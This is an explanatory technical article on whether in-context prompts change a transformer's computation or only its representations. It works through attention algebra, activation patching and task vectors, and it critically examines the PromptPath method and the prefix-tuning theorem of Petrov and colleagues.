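# Shallow task adaptation in in-context learning: do prompts change a model's computation or only its representations?

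## What would it mean for a prompt to change the computation?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its stored weights. The prompt is whatever the user supplies when using the model, such as text for a language model or images or other data for a visual one. Researchers disagree about how deep this adaptation goes. On one view, which *PromptPath* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls shallow task adaptation, the examples only convey which task the user means, and the model processes the new input in the same way whatever the examples were. On the opposing view, the examples also change the processing. Distinguishing these views requires a rough picture of what a model does with a prompt and a decision about what should count as "processing".

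### From prompt to prediction

In the prompt "Spain: Madrid, Japan: Tokyo, France:", the two completed pairs are demonstrations, or inputs with their correct outputs. "France:" is the query, the new input that the model must answer. A competent language model continues with "Paris", although nothing in the prompt mentions capitals. If the demonstrations are instead "Spain: Spanish, Japan: Japanese", the same query yields "French". *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) likens language models to flexible computers that people program in natural language. It distinguishes demonstrations from instructions, which describe the task ("name the capital of this country") without giving examples. The capital and language prompts will serve as the example throughout. They share a query, so any difference in how the model handles "France:" must come from the demonstrations.

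The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises that vector through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or representation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a running sum, in which each part of the model takes in the current state, computes something from it, and adds the result back.

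Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and at token $i$ each head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$, $W_{OV}$ is a stored matrix that fixes what the head copies from a state, and $a_{ij}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. For each token these numbers add up to one, and together they form the attention pattern. The head obtains them by scoring pairs of hidden states against each other with a further stored matrix. Since the sum runs only over $j \le i$, a token draws on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. The demonstrations can therefore leave a mark on the hidden state of "France", whereas "France" can leave none on the demonstrations.

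The MLP part (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's state by one stored matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second stored matrix. Ferrando and colleagues report one interpretation in which the columns of the first matrix act as pattern detectors, and each detector that responds adds its own vector, a row of the second matrix, to the state. After the last layer, the model turns the state of the final token, here the colon, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

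The stored matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay frozen during in-context learning. Researchers also call the numbers $a_{ij}$ "attention weights", but these are not stored, because the model computes them afresh for each prompt.

### Two answers that settle nothing

Each run of the model uses only the pretrained weights and the text of the prompt, as Lincroft and colleagues put it, and every stored matrix is the same under the capital prompt as under the language prompt. But if a prompt had to alter those matrices to change the computation, nothing a user types could ever change it.

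A prompt acts only through representations, since it enters the model as hidden states and all its later effects pass through them. But this would be true even of a prompt that made the model run an entirely different algorithm, so it doesn't settle whether prompts change the computation.

Whether a prompt changes the function a model computes depends only on how we write the function, so we learn nothing about the model from either answer. We can write the model as a fixed function $F(P, x)$ of a prompt $P$ and a query $x$. Fixing the prompt gives a function of the query alone, $f_P(x)$, which maps France to Paris for one $P$ and to French for another. The model can therefore be described as one function with two inputs or as many functions with one input each. A pocket calculator can also be described either way, because pressing the multiplication key changes the operation it performs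 but not its wiring. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) use the many-functions description in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, where a context $c$ determines adapted parameters $\theta(c)$ and the prediction is then $f(x; \theta(c))$. They apply it to both prompting and much older statistical models whose coefficients vary with a measured covariate. Both descriptions fit a prompted model regardless of what happens inside it.

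The question is meaningful only if "computation" is defined as something that could in fact either differ between the two prompts or stay the same. At least four definitions meet that condition. Each has its own measurement, and a prompt may change the computation under one definition but not under another.

### Attention within the query

Under the narrowest definition, the computation changes if the demonstrations alter how each head divides its attention among the query's own tokens. At the colon of "France:", for example, each head splits some of its attention between "France" and the colon itself.

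Demonstrations certainly take some attention for themselves. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, write out the consequence for a single head:

$$\text{output} = (1-\mu)\,A_{\text{query}} + \mu\,A_{\text{demos}}$$

Here $A_{\text{query}}$ is what the head would produce if it attended only to the query's tokens, $A_{\text{demos}}$ is what it would produce if it attended only to the demonstrations, and $\mu$ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without demonstrations a head would put 0.6 of its attention on "France" and 0.4 on the colon, and that half of the total goes to the demonstrations once they are added. The weights on "France" and the colon fall to 0.3 and 0.2, but the ratio between them, which is what this definition concerns, is still three to two.

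The equation does not guarantee that the ratio stays the same throughout a whole model. It must stay the same in the first layer, apart from effects of token position, because the states of "France" and the colon contain nothing from the demonstrations yet. From the second layer on, those states contain information from the demonstrations, so the scores that the head computes from them may change. This can be tested by recording the head's attention pattern under each prompt, rescaling the query's portion to sum to one, and comparing the results. If adaptation is shallow, the rescaled pattern should be the same under the capital prompt and the language prompt. If the computation changes, the ratio might be four to one under one prompt and three to two under the other. This example is a lenient test because both tasks need the word "France". A stricter test would use a query that names two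 countries, with prompts asking for the capital of the first or of the second.

### The components that produce the answer

A head can have the same attention pattern in two tasks but affect the answer in only one of them. A broader definition of computation therefore includes which heads and layers causally produce the answer, a set researchers call a circuit. If adaptation is shallow in this sense, the same circuit produces "Paris" under one prompt and "French" under the other, with different information passing through it. Otherwise, some heads that "Paris" depends on will have no effect on "French".

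Researchers can look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations. For example, they could collect the colon's hidden states under many capital prompts and many language prompts, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. High accuracy at layer 10 would indicate that information about the task is present there, but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, it would not show that the model uses that information. The probe might also have learned the distinction itself rather than finding it in the activations, which researchers check by training a second probe on randomised labels.

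Activation patching goes further by intervening on the model. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers overwrite some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observe how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its hidden states. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the state at one layer and one token with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that state was sufficient to carry the difference between the two answers in this setting, whereas the relevant information lay elsewhere if it still outputs "Rome".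 Repeating this over layers, tokens and heads maps where the information is carried.

The map depends on which two prompts are contrasted. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, notes that in patching, the contrasting prompt "essentially defines the task". In the running example, swapping the demonstrations and keeping the query would locate the components that carry the identity of the task, while swapping "France" for "Kenya" and keeping the demonstrations would locate the components that carry the country through to the answer. For a claim about how the model processes the query, the relevant comparison is between the France–Kenya map under the capital prompt and the one under the language prompt.

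The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) overstates the strength of patching evidence when it credits the method with "definitive causal claims". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, caution that the choice of metric and corruption method can lead to disparate results. Later components may also compensate for an intervention, an effect known as self-repair, and so hide the contribution of the disturbed component. A difference between the two maps therefore means little unless it exceeds the difference between two maps of the same task made with different demonstrations.

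### A constant shift or one that depends on the query

The equation for a single head can be rearranged:

$$\text{output} = A_{\text{query}} + \mu\,(A_{\text{demos}} - A_{\text{query}})$$

Jiang and colleagues call the second term a shift because it is what the demonstrations add to the head's ordinary output. This raises the question of whether the shift is the same for every query. An old finding about word vectors offers an analogy. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", so a single direction represents "capital of". A prompt for capitals might only supply such a direction, a prompt for languages might supply another, and the rest of the model would work as before. Work on task vectors builds on this possibility, as does the idea of a function vector, which *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang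 and colleagues, 2026) defines as an activation direction that drives the task behaviour.

Taken literally, a constant shift is more than the formula allows, for $\mu$, $A_{\text{demos}}$ and $A_{\text{query}}$ all vary with the query in general. The question is how well a constant approximates the real thing. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, provide a way to put it. They run the same query and answer through the model with and without demonstrations, subtract one set of attention outputs from the other at every layer, and call the difference the demonstration effect. They then approximate it as

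$$Z\,\Delta W + \Delta b$$

where $\Delta b$ is one fixed vector for the task, and $Z\,\Delta W$ depends on $Z$, the activations that the attention heads produce without demonstrations. If $\Delta b$ does nearly all the work, the prompt's effect is a constant. The running example suggests a plain version of the test. Average the capital prompt's effect over many countries, add that average to a run on "Kenya:" with no demonstrations, and see whether "Nairobi" comes out. A constant shift predicts that it will, and that the language prompt's average will give "Swahili" or "English" instead.

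Neither outcome necessarily holds under the other definitions. A constant vector added at layer 10 still passes through the nonlinear MLP layers above it, where it may activate quite different detectors, so a prompt can be shallow by this measure and deep by the test of components. A shift that depends on the query also does not always involve new processing. In an intermediate case, which Jiang and colleagues build into their method, the direction of the shift stays fixed in each head and only its length varies with the query.

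### A rule the model did not have

The tasks so far are ones the model can already do. Its training text is full of capitals and languages, so both prompts may only be triggering existing abilities, which is called task recognition. In task learning, the model would acquire from the demonstrations an input-output rule that it did not already have. We can't distinguish the two with the capital and language prompts, because both hypotheses predict "Paris" and "French".

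A third prompt for the same query, "Spain: blick, Japan: dorp, Italy: blick, Kenya: dorp, France:", can test whether demonstrations teach the model a new rule or only select among rules it already has. The demonstrations fit the rule that European countries are "blick" and other countries are "dorp", which presumably appears in no training text. If demonstrations only select among existing rules, the model should fall back on a familiar continuation such as "Paris" or pick one of the two nonsense words at random. If it can learn the rule, it should reliably label countries that aren't in the demonstrations, answering "blick" for France and "dorp" for Peru. Accuracy on those countries can be measured without examining attention patterns or circuits inside the model.

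It is hard to say what counts as new. A model can already sort countries by continent, and only the connection with "blick" is new, so it could succeed by finding the most similar demonstration and copying its label. A defender of pure recognition might also reply that the model had merely recognised the generic task of sorting things as the examples do. A stricter variant uses labels whose usual meanings conflict with the rule. Kirsanov and colleagues include such a condition in a study of sentiment, where they consistently swap the labels so that, for instance, joyful sentences are labelled "Anger". A version with countries would label Spain "Asia" and Japan "Europe", and count "Asia" as the correct answer for France. The model could no longer rely on the labels' familiar meanings, but it could still reach this answer by copying the label of a similar demonstration.

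Prompting can be compared with training, which can teach a model a rule by changing its weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common method that trains few parameters. It freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$ instead of $W_0$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension of 8, they have 65,536 trainable numbers between them, about 0.4% of the some 16.8 million in $W_0$. After LoRA training on the blick and dorp pairs, a researcher can give the model "France:" with no demonstrations. A correct answer then comes from the changed weights, and the researcher can use the same unseen countries to test how closely prompting with frozen weights matches LoRA training.

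## What is the argument that in-context learning adapts only shallowly?

Zhang, Shao and colleagues use "shallow task adaptation" to describe what they see as a fault in existing in-context learning methods. In August 2026 they proposed PromptPath as a remedy, in which each prompt produces its own LoRA-style change to the model's matrices. They describe the fault in general terms but test PromptPath only on visual models, whose prompts look quite different from text prompts like "Spain: Madrid, Japan: Tokyo, France:".

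For images, the prompt is a single picture divided into quarters. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Collaboration Over Competition*, describe the usual layout, in which a demonstration image and its label fill the top half, the query image sits at the bottom left, and the model fills in the bottom right. If the label is a mask marking a dog, the model should produce a mask for the query. If the label is a coloured copy of a grey photograph, the model should colour the query.

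For three-dimensional shapes, the prompt consists of point clouds, sets of points that trace an object's surface. *MICAS* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers four tasks: reconstruction (filling in a sparse cloud), denoising (removing stray points), registration (aligning a shape) and part segmentation (marking parts, such as the legs of a chair). The demonstration is an input cloud with its correct output, and one small transformer handles all four tasks. Its training examples already contain demonstrations. It is therefore trained to learn in context on the same tasks that later appear in its prompts, whereas a language model usually acquires this ability from ordinary text.

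### From task cues to a fixed pathway

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model uses demonstrations as cues from which it infers the intended task.
2. These cues act on representations in the early layers, and their influence fades in later layers.
3. The pathway that the query takes through the network depends on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.
4. The model therefore cannot specialise its processing for a task, and its inference is hard to interpret.

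Zhang, Shao and colleagues conclude that prompts should control the pathway as well as the representations.

The weak form of the premise about cues is hard to dispute, since demonstrations of capitals must somehow convey that the user wants capitals. But the argument needs the stronger claim that demonstrations do little else. The premise about the pathway also needs evidence if "pathway" means the procedure that the model carries out with its stored matrices, and it is trivial otherwise. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that a transformer with frozen weights can emulate a broad class of algorithms, with the prompt determining which one it runs. They choose the weights for this purpose, so the proof doesn't show that any trained vision model works this way, but it does show that fixed weights alone don't imply a fixed procedure.

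Zhang, Shao and colleagues cite three earlier works as evidence. The most relevant is by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), who prove a limit on what a prompt can do to attention. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, trace how information passes from an image to the words of a question about it, in prompts that contain no demonstrations. *Visual In-Context Learning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), cited for the claim that the prompt's influence fades, proposes a method for retrieving and summarising demonstrations. None of the three works studies the kinds of model that PromptPath extends, so they support the diagnosis of those models only by analogy.

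The conclusion about interpretability is also not obvious. If every prompt sent the query along the same pathway, a researcher could map that pathway once and reuse the map for every task, so shallow adaptation would make models easier to interpret. Zhang, Shao and colleagues seem to mean only that an observer can't see from a fixed pathway how the model treats one task differently from another.

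### Early in the network or superficial in kind

In this argument, "shallow" covers two claims. The first is that the prompt's influence occurs in the early layers. The second is that the prompt determines what the model computes on but not how it computes. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, because an influence in the early layers could still change how the model computes.

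Demonstrations that influence only an early layer could still change which components produce the answer. Suppose that a language model has 32 layers and that the demonstrations change the state of "France" in layer 3, after which no layer uses them again. That change could still cause one set of heads in layer 20 to retrieve "Paris" under the capital prompt, and a different set to retrieve "French" under the language prompt. An influence can also be late and superficial. Demonstrations written in uppercase, such as "Spain: MADRID", might act mainly in the last layers, where the model determines the form of the word, and leave the retrieval of the city unchanged.

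The fading influence of the demonstrations is ambiguous for the same reason. Each layer only adds to the running sum, so information about the task can stay in the query's states long after the model stops attending to the demonstrations. Attention to the demonstrations would then drop in later layers whether or not those layers process the query differently.

### How PromptPath conditions the weights

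PromptPath starts from an existing in-context learning system, keeps the weights of its transformer frozen, and adds two trained parts. One is a library of experts, the usual name for modules of which a network combines some or all for each input. Each of the transformer's four decoder blocks has 1,024 of them, and each expert is a pair of LoRA matrices, $B$ and $A$. The other part is a router, a network that sets how much each expert contributes. For a given query, the system works as follows:

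1. The router takes the demonstration's input and output and extracts features of the task from them.
2. From these features it computes weights for the experts, with one set for their $B$ matrices and another for their $A$ matrices. The weights can be positive or negative.
3. In each decoder block, the system combines the weighted experts and adds the result to the frozen matrices of the attention part.
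4. The block then processes the query with the altered matrices.

If $P$ is the prompt and $W_0$ a frozen matrix, the block computes with

$$W(P) = W_0 + B(P)\,A(P)$$

In ordinary LoRA, $B$ and $A$ are fixed after training, but here they vary with the prompt $P$. A token with state $x$ yields $xW_0 + xB(P)A(P)$. The second term depends on both $P$ and $x$, so the prompt can do more at this point than add a constant vector.

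The additions are larger than the model they extend. The experts contain 151 million trainable parameters and the router 73 million, whereas *Explore In-Context Learning for 3D Point Cloud Understanding* (2023) reports about 29 million for the underlying point-cloud model. Even so, Zhang, Shao and colleagues found that the additions increased the time per sample only from 44.6 to 45.9 milliseconds.

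The systems that PromptPath extends already adapt to the prompt. For point clouds it builds on MICAS, the method of Shao and colleagues, which changes how the system divides a cloud into patches. The transformer receives 64 patches, each built around a centre point, and earlier systems picked the centres with a geometric rule that spreads them far apart. That rule tends to pick outliers, which is harmful when the task is to remove stray points. MICAS instead computes a task feature from the demonstration,

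$$F_{\text{task}} = \Phi(X_p \oplus Y_p)$$

where $X_p$ and $Y_p$ are the demonstration's input and output, $\oplus$ joins them, and $\Phi$ is a trained encoder. It then combines this feature with the features of each point in the cloud to choose the centres. In one version of the model, this step alone raised the part segmentation score from 79.9 to 87.6. The same cloud therefore enters the transformer as different patches under different prompts.

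For images, PromptPath builds on Condenser, which Wang and colleagues designed to merge up to 32 demonstrations into one. For each patch of the query image, Condenser attends to the patches at the same position in the demonstrations. With a frozen vision model and 16 demonstrations, Condenser scores 46.63 on segmentation. The same model scores 27.56 with a single random demonstration and no Condenser. A plain average of the 16 demonstrations scores only 17.23, so the gain depends on selecting what is relevant to the query. PromptPath's experiments therefore compare systems that use the prompt to shape only the transformer's input with systems that use it to shape both the input and the attention matrices.

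### What the experiments found

Segmentation scores are in mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and correct regions by their combined area and averages the results, with 100 as a perfect score. The other point-cloud tasks use the Chamfer distance between a predicted cloud $R$ and the correct cloud $G$:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\min_{g\in G}\lVert r-g\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\min_{r\in R}\lVert g-r\rVert^2$$

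This metric averages the squared distance from each predicted point to the nearest correct one, then adds the same average from each correct point to the nearest predicted one. Lower values are better, and the published figures are multiplied by 1,000.

On images, PromptPath raised the segmentation score from Condenser's 46.63 to 48.66. The test has four parts with different object categories, and the gain was about 1.5 points in three of them and 3.75 in the fourth. The object detection score rose from 44.64 to 46.51, and the colouring error fell from 0.54 to 0.51. When Zhang, Shao and colleagues trained on one image collection and tested on another, PromptPath scored 41.41 to Condenser's 40.52, a smaller gain.

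The point-cloud model comes in two versions. One processes the input and output clouds in parallel and merges them after several blocks, while the other joins them before they enter the transformer. In the parallel version, part segmentation rose from 86.8 to 89.5, and the error fell on the other three tasks. Zhang, Shao and colleagues also ran controls that separate the effect of adding experts from the effect of letting the prompt weight them. If all experts get equal weight, the change to the matrices is the same for every prompt, as in ordinary LoRA. The results for the parallel version are:

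| System | Reconstruction error | Denoising error | Registration error | Part segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICAS, no experts | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 86.8 |
| Equal weights, in the ablation | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 88.1 |
| Equal weights, as a "static" baseline | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 85.5 |
| Simple linear router ("dynamic" baseline) | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 89.6 |
| PromptPath | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 89.5 |

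In the ablation, equally weighted experts account for 1.3 of the 2.7 points gained on part segmentation, so nearly half of that gain requires no prompt-dependent routing. The case for routing is much stronger in the version that joins the clouds first, where equal weights raised the registration error from 9.8 to 16.9, whereas PromptPath's router lowered it to 7.8. Zhang, Shao and colleagues suggest that joining the clouds entangles their features, so a single change shared by all tasks interferes with some of them.

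The smaller differences are less reliable. The two equal-weight rows have nearly the same description, but their segmentation scores differ by 2.6 points, almost as much as PromptPath's whole gain. Raising the experts' rank from 16 to 32 also increased the denoising error from 3.3 to 4.1. The tables don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of this is noise. The controls do show that prompt-dependent weighting helps beyond the extra parameters, since the linear router beats both equal-weight versions on every task. The evidence for PromptPath's own router is weaker, because it beats the linear one on the three error measures but not on part segmentation.

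### Whether the gains support the diagnosis

The experiments show that changing the attention matrices according to the prompt improves the results. This improvement doesn't establish the diagnosis that the unmodified model's computation was the same for every prompt, because a model whose computation already varied with the prompt could also benefit from 224 million additional parameters that vary with it.

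Modules of this kind also help where there are no demonstrations. *Parameters as Experts* (2026) uses a router to assemble low-rank matrices from the input during ordinary adaptation of vision models, and credits these matrices with more powerful features. Other faults could also explain the point-cloud models' weaknesses. *Deformation-based In-Context Learning for Point Cloud Understanding* attributes them to training, in which the model predicts masked parts of the output using information about the output that is unavailable at inference. Better scores after fixing one fault do not show that this fault was what limited the model.

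Changing the weights does not always work better than changing the input. Wang and colleagues compared Condenser, which changes the input, with LoRA, which changes the weights, on the same vision model and with about the same number of trained parameters. LoRA scored 39.49 on segmentation, while Condenser scored 44.14 with one demonstration and 46.63 with sixteen. LoRA applied the same weight change to every prompt, so the comparison does not test PromptPath's routing, but it does show that adaptation through the input can achieve more than the word "shallow" suggests.

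One of PromptPath's robustness tests counts somewhat against the diagnosis. MICAS normally picks the most promising of several demonstrations for each query. When Zhang, Shao and colleagues replaced these with random demonstrations of the same task, its registration error rose by 4.8, from 3.7 to about 8.5. If a demonstration only conveyed that the task was registration, any clear example of registration should have done nearly as well. Poor examples may convey the task less clearly, though, and the test can't rule that out. PromptPath's error rose by only 1.3, which is useful in practice but also means that PromptPath depends less than MICAS on what distinguishes one demonstration of a task from another.

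The contrast between a fixed and a dynamic pathway also depends on judging the two systems by different standards. After training, PromptPath as a whole is still a fixed function of the prompt and the query. $B(P)A(P)$ varies, but PromptPath computes it from the prompt just as any transformer computes its attention weights. *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* extends this comparison by treating each attention head as a combination of mixture-of-experts models and trained prompt tokens as new experts added to them. PromptPath does give the prompt a more direct way to alter how the model transforms each query token, though this difference in design may be one of degree.

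A researcher could test this directly by giving MICAS, before adding any experts, the same noisy chair with a denoising demonstration and then with a segmentation demonstration. They could compare the attention among the chair's patches in the two cases and use activation patching to find which heads each answer depends on. The published experiments compare scores and routing weights, so they don't show whether attention within the query or the set of active components stays fixed in the original model, or whether its prompts act as a constant shift.

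Testing on a task left out of training comes closer to showing whether demonstrations can convey a new rule. Zhang, Shao and colleagues trained PromptPath and the baseline, MICAS, on reconstruction, denoising and registration, then tested them on part segmentation. MICAS scored 77.5 and PromptPath 85.8, respectively 9.3 and 3.7 points lower than when trained on all four tasks. The test had no equal-weight version, so we can't tell how much of PromptPath's advantage comes from routing. Shao and colleagues report 24.2 for copying the demonstration's output, so MICAS must have used the demonstration together with the query to perform a task left out of this training. If the frozen transformer had also had no training on segmentation, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that MICAS only infers which familiar task the user means. However, segmentation may reuse much of what the other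 three tasks require.

### Interpreting the router

Zhang, Shao and colleagues also claim that routing makes the computation interpretable. They show heatmaps of the expert weights in one decoder block for a single inference example, and mark some experts as active across tasks and others as specific to one. They also compare routing vectors, which list the weights that the router assigns to the experts. Their measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For prompts of the same task, the average similarity is between 0.56 and 0.73 for the $A$ matrices and between 0.38 and 0.44 for the $B$ matrices. For prompts of different tasks, it is between −0.08 and −0.35.

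The routing vectors clearly separate the four tasks. Like a successful probe, this shows that the router's output contains information about the task. But the task feature that MICAS computes from its demonstrations might separate the tasks just as well, and only comparing the two could show whether PromptPath is easier to interpret in this respect.

A router that only classified each prompt as one of four tasks and then applied a stored change for that task would also produce high similarities within tasks and low ones across them. PromptPath's prompts would then still be cues to the intended task, although each task would have its own module. The router probably does more than this, because a similarity of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, so prompts for the same task receive quite different weights. Replacing each routing vector with the average for its task would show whether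 those differences matter. If the scores stayed the same, the router would be doing little more than identifying the task.

None of these measurements shows what an expert does to a point cloud. An expert with a large weight during denoising might suppress stray points, or it might have an effect that other experts cancel. Researchers could test this by removing the experts that appear specific to denoising and checking whether denoising suffers while the other tasks do not. The closest published result comes from a test of how many experts the model needs. In the version that joins the clouds first, keeping only the expert with the largest positive weight gave a part segmentation score of 87.8 and a registration error of 10.0, no better than having no experts (87.9 and 9.8). Keeping every expert with a positive weight lowered the registration error only to 9.7, while also including those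 with negative weights lowered it to 7.8. Much of the benefit therefore comes from many experts acting together, including some with negative weights, and a researcher who looked only at the most active experts in a heatmap would miss it.

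## Can a prompt change what the model attends to?

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that within a single attention layer, nothing placed before the query can change how a head divides its attention among the query's own tokens. The theorem concerns attention within the query, which is the narrowest definition of computation. Zhang, Shao and colleagues cite this work, among others, for shallow task adaptation.

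The theorem concerns prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). This method keeps a model's weights frozen and trains free vectors that are placed before the input at every layer, where a text prompt would have the hidden states of its tokens. Soft prompting is a weaker method that trains such vectors only at the input. The theorem also covers text prompts that precede the query, because each corresponds to some prefix. The query doesn't affect the hidden states of the demonstrations before it, so a researcher could record those states at every layer and use them as a prefix with exactly the same effect. Any limit on what prefixes can do therefore applies to these prompts too. The argument fails for instructions placed after the query, because their states depend on it.

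### One attention layer

For token $i$, a head computes a score $e_{ij}$ for each token $j$ that it can draw on, and turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(e_{ir})}$$

Now place one prefix vector $s$ before the query, with score $e_{is}$. The score $e_{ij}$ depends only on the states of tokens $i$ and $j$, so the numerator stays as it was and only the denominator grows:

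$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\exp(e_{is}) + \sum_r \exp(e_{ir})} = (1-\alpha_i)\,a_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Every weight within the query shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them is unchanged.

For example, if the exponentiated scores are 3 for "France" and 2 for the colon, the ratio of their attention weights stays at 1.5 whether the prefix scores 5 and gets half the attention or scores 45 and gets nine tenths. Fine-tuning can change this ratio because it changes the matrices that produce the scores, so it can raise one score and lower another.

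The head's output follows directly. If $t_i$ is its output without the prefix, and $W_V$ is the stored matrix that it applies to each state it copies, then

$$t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

This is the single-head equation from the first section, with one vector in place of the demonstrations. Petrov and colleagues describe the effect as a bias in a constant direction. That is true of the added term $\alpha_i W_V s$, but the direction of the net change, $\alpha_i(W_V s - t_i)$, generally varies with the original output $t_i$. Let $W_V s$ be (2, 8) and let the prefix receive half the attention. An output of (6, 4) for "France" becomes (4, 6), and an output of (8, 8) for "Kenya" becomes (5, 8). Both outputs move halfway towards (2, 8), but in different directions. So even the simplest prefix does not quite produce the constant shift that researchers look for when they study task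 vectors.

With several prefix vectors, the added term itself varies with the query:

$$t'_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_V s_j + \Big(1-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\Big)\,t_i$$

The made-up rule from the first section labels European countries "blick" and others "dorp". A head in some later layer might give 0.4 of its attention to a state carrying "blick" and 0.1 to one carrying "dorp" when the query is France, and the reverse when it is Peru. The head would then add mostly "blick" for France and mostly "dorp" for Peru. That would be enough to label new countries correctly without changing the ratio of attention between the country and the colon. The theorem therefore allows a prompt to convey a new rule.

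In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the distribution of attention over the prefix vectors barely changed with the input. They conjecture that training must make each vector both attract attention and supply a useful direction, and that these goals conflict. Demonstrations in a text prompt are not trained for either purpose, so the finding may not apply to them.

### What small transformers learned from a prefix

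To see what a model can learn under this restriction, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on simple tasks, so they knew which skills each model had. The first model, with one layer and one attention head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order and got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix of one vector reached 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and fine-tuning could reverse this order while the prefix could not.

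The second model had one layer with four heads and was trained equally on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task applied, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on the others to 1% or less. With a prefix, the model sorted in descending order correctly 90% of the time, which the first model could not do. The second model already had one head that attended to the largest digits first, one that attended to the smallest first and two that followed the original order.

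Petrov and colleagues suggest that the heads compute all four answers in parallel, and that the prefix's shift leads the MLP to select one. As evidence, they show that the attention layer's outputs cluster by task when a prefix is present. This is weak support, since the formula already implies that a prefix pulls all outputs towards a common point. But in a one-layer model, the prefix can affect the answer only by changing the heads' outputs, so that change must select the task even if the heads do not compute all four answers in parallel.

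When the model is about to write its first digit, each head divides its attention among the input digits in the same proportions under the ascending and descending prefixes. The model still writes the smallest digit under the ascending prefix and the largest under the descending one, so attention maps would not reveal which digit it selects. Activation patching would probably show that the two answers depend on different heads. In that case, the prefix changes the computation if "computation" means the components that produce the answer, but not if it means attention within the query.

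A third experiment used tasks the model had not been trained on. One combined two familiar skills, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. The other was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 2, 0, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2.

| Model trained on | Target task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Descending order | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
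| Four tasks | Descending order | 90% | "high", no figure given |
| Four tasks | Ascending order, then add one | 93% | not reported |
| Four tasks | Counting occurrences | 0–1% | 92% (LoRA) |

The counting comparison is the most informative because it rules out a shortage of parameters as the reason the prefix failed. A prefix of twelve vectors scored 0%, even though it had exactly as many trainable parameters as the LoRA update. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can elicit or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach a skill that needs new attention patterns.

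The LoRA result also complicates that explanation. Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the MLPs, so it left the first layer's attention unchanged. It could change attention in later layers only by changing the states that reach them, and a prefix can change those states too. Either the prefix could not change them in the way the task required, or training failed to find a prefix that could. The depth of the models is also uncertain. The manuscript gives 40 layers for the model that failed at counting with ten vectors and 4 for the one in the LoRA comparison, yet describes the two as pretrained in exactly the same way.

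### From the second layer on

The theorem takes the states of the query's tokens as given, but after the first layer they already carry the prefix's contribution.

Petrov and colleagues work out the consequence for two attention layers with nothing between them, leaving out the MLP, the running sum and normalisation. Write $b$ for $W_V s$, the vector that the prefix adds in the first layer, and $H$ for the matrix with which the second layer scores pairs of states. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

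$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\, b^\top H b + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\, t_i^\top H b + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\, b^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\, t_i^\top H t_j$$

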